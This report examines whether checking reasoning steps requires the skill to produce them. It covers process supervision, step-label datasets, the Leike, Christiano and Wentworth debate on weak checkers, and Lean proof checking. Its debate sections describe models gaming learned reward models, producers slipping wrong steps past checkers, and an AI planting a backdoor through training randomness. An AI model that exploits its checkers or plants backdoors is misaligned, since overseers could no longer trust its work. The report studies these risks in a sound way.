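# Whether checking a reasoning step requires the competence to produce it

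## Steps, step labels and what it means to check one

In AI research, paid labellers, language models and sometimes computer programs judge whether each line of a written argument is right. Developers use these judgments to test and train models. This report calls the person or AI model that writes the argument the producer, and whoever or whatever judges it the checker. The checker is often less skilled than the producer and could not have written the argument. Trusting such a checker makes sense only if checking takes less skill than producing, and it is not obvious that it always does.

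The five lines below show what there is to check. The first three, which contain a mistake, come from an example in Xiao and Zhu (2026), *Foundations of Large Language Models*. The last two carry the mistake through to an answer. The problem is to find x and y, given that 2x + y = 10 and x − y = 2.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. The second equation gives x = y + 2. | correct |
| 2. Substituting this into the first gives 2(y + 2) + y = 10. | correct |
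| 3. Expanding gives 2y + 2 + y = 10, so 3y + 2 = 10. | wrong |
| 4. Therefore y = 8/3. | depends on the convention |
| 5. Therefore x = 8/3 + 2 = 14/3. | depends on the convention |

Doubling y + 2 gives 2y + 4, so step 3 should end in 3y + 4 = 10, which leads to y = 2 and x = 4. Each line is a step, a unit of the argument that asserts something based on what came before, and the mark beside it is a step label. A checker can also detect an error without reading any of the steps. Substituting 14/3 and 8/3 into the first equation gives 12 on the left side instead of 10, which shows that there is a mistake but not where it is.

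### Grading answers and grading steps

Outcome supervision trains a model using feedback on only the final result. The solution above would get a single label, "wrong", and the training algorithm would have to determine which of the five lines caused the error. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so it would identify step 3 as the mistake.

The research organisation Ought argued in 2022 for process over outcomes, because some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, offer no outcomes to train on, and because a powerful system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school maths. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions and a model trained only on whether its answers were right gave wrong final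 answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). Among solutions with right answers, however, 11.4% of the imitator's contained a wrong step, against 19.8% for the model trained on answers. Both figures are rough, because annotators disagreed a good deal about what counted as a wrong step. One solution, to a problem about face masks used every two days, included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12.

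The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning can be much wider on harder problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by two models trained on outcomes. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the readers found sound reasoning in only 39.7% of the solutions. Among the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models answered 13 correctly but justified none of those answers.

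People can't grade every step that a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of step labels and train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict them. It takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a score for that next step. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself learned, so it can be biased, and the model in training can learn to exploit it. The reward model will also learn any mistake that the labellers made consistently.

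### The PRM800K labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which the researchers had tuned to write one step per line. To qualify, labellers had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time.

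Each step got one of three labels. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context, and contained only computations that a reader could verify easily. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Everything else was negative. A true step that took real work to confirm could therefore earn a negative label. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses similar criteria and states explicitly that a step should be marked bad if verifying it takes detailed calculations or obscure references. Rules like these shift difficulty from the checker to the producer, who has to write steps that a labeller can follow.

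Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer to each problem, which they thought would help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings, but no reference solution, because they did not want to tie them to one approach. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution. The researchers also chose mainly solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly. Labellers could therefore usually expect an error and had the correct answer to guide them, which made the task easier than judging an argument without that information. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators even more help, in the form of a full reference solution. Neither dataset shows that people can check steps without such help.

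The labels worked as training material. A process reward model trained on PRM800K picked a correct solution from many samples for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent exams and contests, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Because those two reward models were trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on matched data, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and process supervision again did better. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), researchers have since also labelled steps automatically and semi-automatically, for instance by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

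### Valid, true, justified, useful

Guo and colleagues write a step's correctness label as a function of the problem P, the earlier steps, and the step itself.

V(P, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) = 1 if step sᵢ follows from P and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise.

A solution is correct when V equals 1 for every step. The inputs to V exclude later steps, and they include the final answer only when it is the step being checked.

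A step can be valid in this sense and still be false. Step 4 above follows from step 3, because if 3y + 2 = 10 then y is 8/3, but y is actually 2. Labelling schemes treat such steps differently. Lightman and colleagues would have stopped at step 3 and left the last two lines unlabelled. Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on learned checkers, lets the checker output anything after a faulty step. The disagreement does little harm. Up to the first invalid step, validity and truth coincide, because whatever follows from a true starting point is true.

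Justification causes more trouble because "follows from", read strictly, allows a step of any size. The values y = 2 and x = 4 follow from the two equations, so a solution that states only those values contains only valid steps. A one-line "proof" that restates a deep theorem is valid in the same sense if the theorem is true, but a checker would have to prove the theorem to find that out. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates validity from coherence. If a middle step is deleted from a correct solution, the next step is still valid because a reader could eventually deduce it, but it is no longer coherent, the paper's term for a step whose preconditions appear on the page.

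How much of the reasoning must be written out depends on the reader, and labellers disagree about it. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one research team marked as a necessary step in an explanation and another marked as unnecessary. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a similar disagreement in mathematics. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a widely used test of how well checkers find the first error, counts a missing justification as an error only when it affects the solution's validity. The LeanPRM team suspects that this difference explains most of its checker's shortfall on ProcessBench, but has not tested this.

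A step can also be valid, true and justified but useless, such as writing "x − y = 2 also means y = x − 2" after step 1. PRM800K labels such lines neutral, and *Verify to Amplify* leaves progress out of its definition. Uesato and colleagues' instructions to annotators combine correctness and progress by defining a "major mistake" as either incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Judging whether a step would have to be undone requires seeing where the argument is heading, which is much closer to the skill of producing the argument than judging whether one line follows from another.

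### Three meanings of "the competence to produce it"

The phrase could mean the ability to find the whole argument, the ability to write this step unaided when the argument reaches it, or the ability to prove the step once somebody else has stated it. Suppose that a long proof about prime numbers contains the line

x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2).

Finding the proof may take a mathematician. Writing this line unaided requires thinking to add and subtract 4x², which a good student could easily miss. But once the line is written, anyone who can multiply out brackets can prove it.

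So a checker can confirm this line without being able to find the proof and without knowing the trick. If "competence" meant either of those, checking would clearly not require it. The question is harder if competence means the ability to prove a step once it is stated. To know that a step follows, a checker needs a reason, and a complete reason is a proof. For the factorisation, the proof is routine. But if the line instead read "it is easy to see that the sequence converges", the checker would have to find the argument that the producer left out, which may be the hardest part of the problem. On this reading, checking a step includes some of the work of producing it, and what matters is how much of that work it can include.

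*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics in the age of generative AI, distinguishes bounded checks, which are easier than doing the work, from unbounded ones, which require "essentially the competence needed to have done the work", and often more. It classes deciding that a proof step is valid, and not merely plausible, as unbounded. This is too strong as a claim about proof steps in general, since expanding 2(y + 2) is a proof step and checking it is clearly bounded. The claim is more convincing for steps whose reasons the producer never wrote down.

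A checker who tries and fails to prove such a step also cannot tell from that failure alone whether the step is false or they lack the skill to prove it.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker who gives doubtful steps the benefit of the doubt will sometimes pass a wrong one (a false acceptance), while one who rejects whatever remains unproved will sometimes fail a correct one (a false rejection). *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses these terms for step checking, but the meaning of the more common term "positive" varies between papers. Guo and colleagues call an incorrect solution positive, so their false positive is a false rejection. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) call correct work positive in *Hard2Verify*, a test built on olympiad-level proofs, so their false positive is a false acceptance.

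Two rates avoid the muddle. The catch rate is the share of wrong steps that the checker rejects, and the pass rate for correct work is the share of correct steps that the checker accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Take 100 steps, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong, and four invented checkers:

| Checker | Correct steps passed (of 90) | Wrong steps caught (of 10) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
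|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 45 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 50% | 50% |
| Careful | 81 (90%) | 7 (70%) | 88% | 80% |
| Suspicious | 45 (50%) | 9 (90%) | 54% | 70% |

The checker that passes everything ranks first on plain accuracy, although it has caught no errors, and ties with the coin on balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy doesn't show how errors accumulate over a long argument. If the careful checker's mistakes are independent, it will pass every step of a flawless 20-step proof only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20).

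### Training past the labellers

In training, a false rejection withholds reward from good reasoning, while a false acceptance rewards bad reasoning and leads the model to produce more of it. If a checker has to be as competent as the producer, a model that reasons better than its labellers will write steps they cannot grade, and false acceptances will be concentrated in the reasoning that people most need to check. Step labels could then safely train a model only up to the labellers' own level of reasoning.

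Uesato and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with computer chips. Measurements of a finished layout's power consumption and area are enough to train a model that designs chip layouts, but grading its design decisions one at a time would take detailed expert knowledge. They concluded that process-based training can stay competitive in general only if human understanding improves, whether through AI assistance, work with experts, or better training and tools for labellers.

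## The argument that checking is easier than producing

Researchers often summarize the case for weaker checkers with a slogan such as "evaluation is easier than generation". The full argument for step labels has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Producing an argument requires a search through many possible steps, most of which lead nowhere.
2. A finished argument shows one path, so the checker doesn't have to search.
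3. Each step on that path is short.
4. A checker can judge a short step on its own.
5. Therefore a checker can judge an argument that it lacked the skill to produce.

Suppose an argument has ten steps and the producer has five plausible moves at each one. The producer then faces 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences, while the checker has ten steps to read. Skilled producers don't try every sequence, because they have a sense of which moves are promising. The claim that checking is easier is appealing because it suggests that a checker could work without that sense.

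### Finding the factors of 8051

Factoring is the usual illustration. Finding the factors of 8051 by trial division means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly, giving 97. Checking the answer "83 × 97" takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1000-digit primes, where recovering the primes is practically impossible but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

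Checking the factorisation of 8051 takes less labour than finding it, but both jobs need only primary-school arithmetic. The 23-to-one ratio therefore doesn't yet show that a less skilled person can check a more skilled one. A better case for the argument is a trick like the one behind the factorisation of x⁴ + 4, which a checker can confirm without being able to think of it. With 8051, the producer could notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

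However, the multiplication checks only the answer, not the steps used to reach it. Suppose the producer had written "8051 ends in 1, so one factor must end in 3 and the other in 7", and then found 83 and 97 by trying such pairs. That step is wrong, because 1 × 1 and 9 × 9 also end in 1, but multiplying 83 by 97 would still confirm the answer.

Or suppose the producer had written "no prime smaller than 83 divides 8051". This step is short and true, but a checker who takes it on its own has to carry out 22 divisions, which is nearly the whole search that the finished argument was supposed to remove. (A checker who already has the factorisation and knows that 83 and 97 are prime can skip these divisions, but a checker reading in order may not have it yet.) Unlike a claim that something exists, which the producer can support with an example, a claim that a search found nothing requires the producer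 to write out the search or leave the checker to repeat it.

### What NP covers

The claim that checking is easier than producing has a formal version in complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but, at least in the worst cases, slow to find.

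The conjecture that P ≠ NP supports this argument less than it first seems to, because easy checking is part of the definition of NP. The conjecture is that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. It doesn't cover problems outside NP, and it doesn't establish whether a particular line of reasoning is easy to check.

NP is also one-sided, since it guarantees short certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. Pointing to an error is often enough to show that an argument contains one, but there is usually no short certificate that an argument is free of errors, which is what a checker asserts by marking every step correct. Formal proofs are the main exception, because a program can check every inference in them, which isn't guaranteed for arguments in ordinary language.

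### Leike's evidence

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for the principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Leike wanted AI to do most of this research while people focused on evaluating the results, so his plan depended on evaluation being easier. He cited the complexity class NP, but most of his examples are from ordinary life. Football crowds can tell who is winning, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working.

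Football spectators mostly read the scoreboard, which records an outcome. Judging whether a particular chess move was a mistake is closer to step labelling, and Leike conceded that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult. He also mentioned nutritional supplements, where buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to judge quality and the market often fills up with bad products.

Leike's most precise evidence is about NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers as an experiment. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. Some of that agreement is luck, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). More importantly, the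 reviewers write such papers themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competent people can judge work in much less time than it took to produce, but it doesn't show whether people who couldn't have written the papers can judge them.

Leike acknowledged exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In both cases the producer knows something that doesn't appear in the product.

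Leike also worried about code that nobody can safely run. If people suspect that a program contains a trojan, they have to find it by reading the code, and he thought rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. In that case, checking would require the competence to produce. An argument in prose is more like this code than like a smartphone, because a reader usually can't try it out to see whether it works.

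Leike also argued that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else. A critic answered that the opposite failure is more likely, because people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. The critic gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher good, including which attacks to worry about. Recognising a good cipher may be quick today only because cryptographers spent so long acquiring the competence to do it.

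### Short claims with long checks

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, applied the idea to training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. By his definition, a task is verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is and if checks are fast, can run many at once, track quality closely, and can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

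Sudoku puzzles fit the slogan well. So does a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works, if not whether it is secure. Wei also gave cases where checking takes as much work as solving. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again. Addition involves no search that checking could avoid, so the first premise fails here. This barely weakens the case for weak checkers, because a task without search may be long but can still be within a weak checker's ability.

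Other cases in Wei's post are more damaging to the argument. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The five-word claim "Eat only bison and broccoli" is easy to propose as a healthy diet, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A short step can depend on long reasons, so the premise that steps are short doesn't support the premise that a checker can judge them alone.

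A step can also be short and quick to check, but only for someone who knows a particular fact. Leike gave the example of training code written by a malicious AI system. The system could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible could read the relevant line of code carefully and still see nothing wrong.

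Wei pointed out that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. Anybody can grade a competition answer with the answer key in hand, and a good set of tests replaces a tedious reading of code. Lightman and colleagues similarly gave their labellers the correct final answers. The labeller needs less competence because whoever wrote the key has already supplied it. If only the producer can solve a problem, there may be nobody else to write the key.

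### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that the slogan generalises from problems that people selected for being easy to check, and gave an example where checking is harder than producing. A program halts if it eventually finishes running. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

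Multiplication can also provide a case where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can multiply two large primes and state that the result has exactly two prime factors, but a checker who sees only the product has to factor it. The check is much easier if the producer also supplies the primes. Likewise, attaching a readable proof that a program halts removes most of the difficulty in Wentworth's example.

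Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, replied that nobody needs to classify every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if the axioms of arithmetic contain a contradiction, can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

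For step labels, this means the checker should reject any step it can't confirm. The labelling rules for PRM800K and VersaPRM already tend toward this. This approach rejects some correct steps, and it works only if the producer can write a clearer step when asked.

Wentworth replied that a checker has to cope with whatever an optimising producer sends. The checker can ask for something clearer when a step looks doubtful, but it has no reason to ask when a wrong step looks fine. If a checker catches 99% of wrong steps and its lapses are independent, a producer that tries 100 different wrong steps has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The producer doesn't have to intend to deceive, because training rewards whatever passes the check.

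Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw something similar in creative writing. When they trained a model on scores from an AI judge with a fixed list of criteria, the scores rose steadily, but the model's stories did not win consistently more often against the original model's. They got better results by having the judge compare stories in pairs and by adding a new criterion at intervals. Human readers then preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The judge in this second method was a frozen copy of the original model, so a checker no stronger than the producer can give useful feedback for a while if the criteria keep changing.

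Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about how good a checker must be. Christiano had said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Wentworth answered that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought that people need a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work, not a guarantee. That seems right for ordinary delegation, where a cheat who is caught loses a job or a reputation. A meaningful chance is less reassuring where one false acceptance could do great damage, or where training repeats the same false acceptance thousands of times.

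Christiano's most useful suggestion was to apply the principle again, to finding errors. Finding a security hole in a program is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually much easier. A second AI system can therefore search for errors, while the weak checker judges only the ones it reports. As evidence, he cited a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he had looked at, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they were shown it. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would rarely record something as a flaw if they couldn't recognise it even when shown. Christiano proposed testing the idea in cases where the truth eventually comes out. For instance, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

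A critic of this kind helps most with wrong steps. When it finds nothing, the checker still has to decide whether the step is right or the critic missed something. The method also assumes that a flawed argument has a specific flaw somebody can point to, but some flawed arguments don't seem to have one.

Christiano and Wentworth came closest to agreement on the differences between fields. Christiano thought that evaluation is much easier than generation in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formal statements, and that a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea without being able to think of one. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle. Wentworth thought that checking is easy in fields that have already found robust mathematical formulations of their concepts, and that alignment research hadn't found them. Christiano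 doubted this explanation, since people can often recognise a good formulation more easily than they can invent it.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of the job that Leike wanted evaluators to do. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each.

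The researchers first scored proposals alone, spending about six minutes on each. Their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would agree with the chosen label 77% of the time, or 83% by a more conventional measure that covered only 50 of the pairs.

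The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs. The others scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

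The models did poorly partly because of a bias that may be fixable. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and six minutes per proposal does seem short.

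The researchers' own disagreements are more informative about checking. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which more care would fix. In another 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Closer reading can't resolve the last two kinds of disagreement, because a proposal's value depends largely on what an experiment will show and whether that will matter, and those answers aren't in the text.

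TASTE therefore counts against extending the claim that checking is easier than producing from proofs and puzzles to research judgement. It does not show that judging proposals is harder than writing them, since nobody measured the two on a common scale, and "right" here means only "what a confident expert preferred". It also gives little evidence about whether a model can detect that line 3 of a calculation doesn't follow from line 2.

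### Several gaps with one name

Papers on language models often call the difference between checking and producing the "generation-verification gap". Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain in *The Future of Facts* that researchers use the term for quite different things, and they distinguish three of them.

The computational gap appears in factoring, where finding a solution takes more work than testing it. The aesthetic gap is between recognising that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant and being able to write it. This gap is hard to measure objectively, and judging stories or research proposals looks more like this kind. The factual gap is between recognition and recall. For example, a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly more often than "What is the capital of France?"

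Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it, so for a time they could check answers that they couldn't produce. But when the researchers continued training with a new answer in place of the old one, the models stated the new answer while accepting both as correct. A checker like this passes most correct work but misses many errors. It may accept a proof step that cites an outdated or mistaken form of a theorem because that form is familiar.

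Motwani and colleagues define the gap differently. A model has one if it gets a better result on average by writing several answers and choosing the best by its own judgment than by writing a single answer. This takes very little skill at checking. Imagine a model whose stories are worth 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, so that one story is worth 0.6 on average. If the model writes two stories and, when they differ, picks the better one only 70% of the time, the average rises to 0.64. That counts as a gap, and it could be useful in training.

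That definition also compares a model's ability to check with its own ability to produce, whereas the argument for step labels compares a weaker system's ability to check with a stronger system's ability to produce. A model can be better at judging than at writing and still be far too weak to judge the steps of a much stronger model.

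## Formal proof: checking steps with no mathematical skill

A formal proof limits how much a single step may do. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each either an axiom from a fixed set or the result of applying a single rule to two earlier statements. If one earlier statement is P and another is "P implies Q", the producer may write Q.

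The proof below uses two axioms, and the arrow means "implies". The producer may put any statements in place of P, Q and R.

- Axiom K: P → (Q → P)
- Axiom S: (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))

The goal is to prove A → A, which isn't one of the axioms.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → ((A → A) → A) | K, with A for P and A → A for Q |
| 2 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | S, with A for P, A → A for Q and A for R |
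| 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | the rule, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A → (A → A) | K, with A for both P and Q |
| 5 | A → A | the rule, from lines 4 and 3 |

To check line 3, a program splits line 2 at its main arrow and confirms that the left part is identical to line 1 and the right part to line 3. It checks line 5 the same way, and for the other lines it only compares the statement with the axiom's pattern. A person could do this without knowing what the arrow means. Finding the proof is harder, because the producer has to think of putting A → A in place of Q, which at first makes the statements longer.

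The program would reject a proof that consisted of line 5 alone. A → A is plainly true, but there are no earlier lines to derive it from, and the rules make no exception for obvious steps.

Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians, has a richer set of rules but works on the same principle. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs and translates their code into the raw form that the kernel reads. Mistakes in those other parts do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proofs that result. It therefore doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI model wrote the proof.

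### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

In the accompanying note, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He published only Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

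Alpöge's note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unfit to post. He later called the 250,000 figure a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. According to the note, the prose version's first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

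Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran checks on the day of the release and recorded that every file compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By that evening, two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof. One, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

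The next day the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Maier noted that at that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

### Buzzard's four questions

The communities organised their statement around four questions for anyone who has to judge Lean code written by AI. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published the questions eight days before the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

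| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts had vetted Mathlib's existing statement | a competent reader |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof | a machine |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | a machine |
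| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independent kernels accepted it | machines, if logicians have built them well |

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one sentence: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. To check this statement, a reader has to know that the negative even integers are the trivial zeros, understand why the definition excludes 1, and confirm that "zeta" in Mathlib is Riemann's function. This takes some number theory, but far less than proving the hypothesis. Alpöge also could not have tailored the statement to fit his proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before.

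Small errors in a statement can be easy to miss. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean allows false statements to be written, though it would reject any attempted proof of this one.

Formal statements in newer areas of mathematics take much more reading to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. This gives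 some reassurance that the statement isn't accidentally false, but none that it isn't accidentally easier to prove than the intended theorem.

Compiling a formal proof requires no mathematical skill, but it can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He compiled the code after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

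A long library could also redefine a term so that the final theorem looks right but means something trivial. Checking that the code proves the intended theorem guards against this. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and programs compared it with the statement in the proof. This comparison is useful only if somebody has supplied the right statement. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code that autumn, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

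Kernels occasionally have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. An independent kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof because the version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the formal report.

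The episode made some logicians doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, contains a partial answer. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had since found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Lean's developers also added checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote the checker con-leche and a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. People still have to trust the official Lean kernel, which checked that proof, and the software that runs con-leche, where a bug could still cause errors. This trust involves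 logic and programming but no number theory, and the same few checkers serve for every theorem.

### A rival proof in prose

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the draft was posted a year earlier than planned, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had already spent months reading it. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several readers had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models. Masullo considered the draft far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

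A public project of about ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. To confirm that step on its own, a checker would have had to prove the hypothesis.

After months of reading, an expert had given no public verdict on the draft, while Alpöge's code, which was far longer, had one within a day. Machine checking depends much less on an argument's length than on whether its inferences are explicit.

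Length still matters a great deal to human readers. Specialists can read a five-page proof and see why it works. People who know nothing about its subject could only run a formal version through a proof checker, but that is enough to check whether the proof is correct.

### What a kernel can do without

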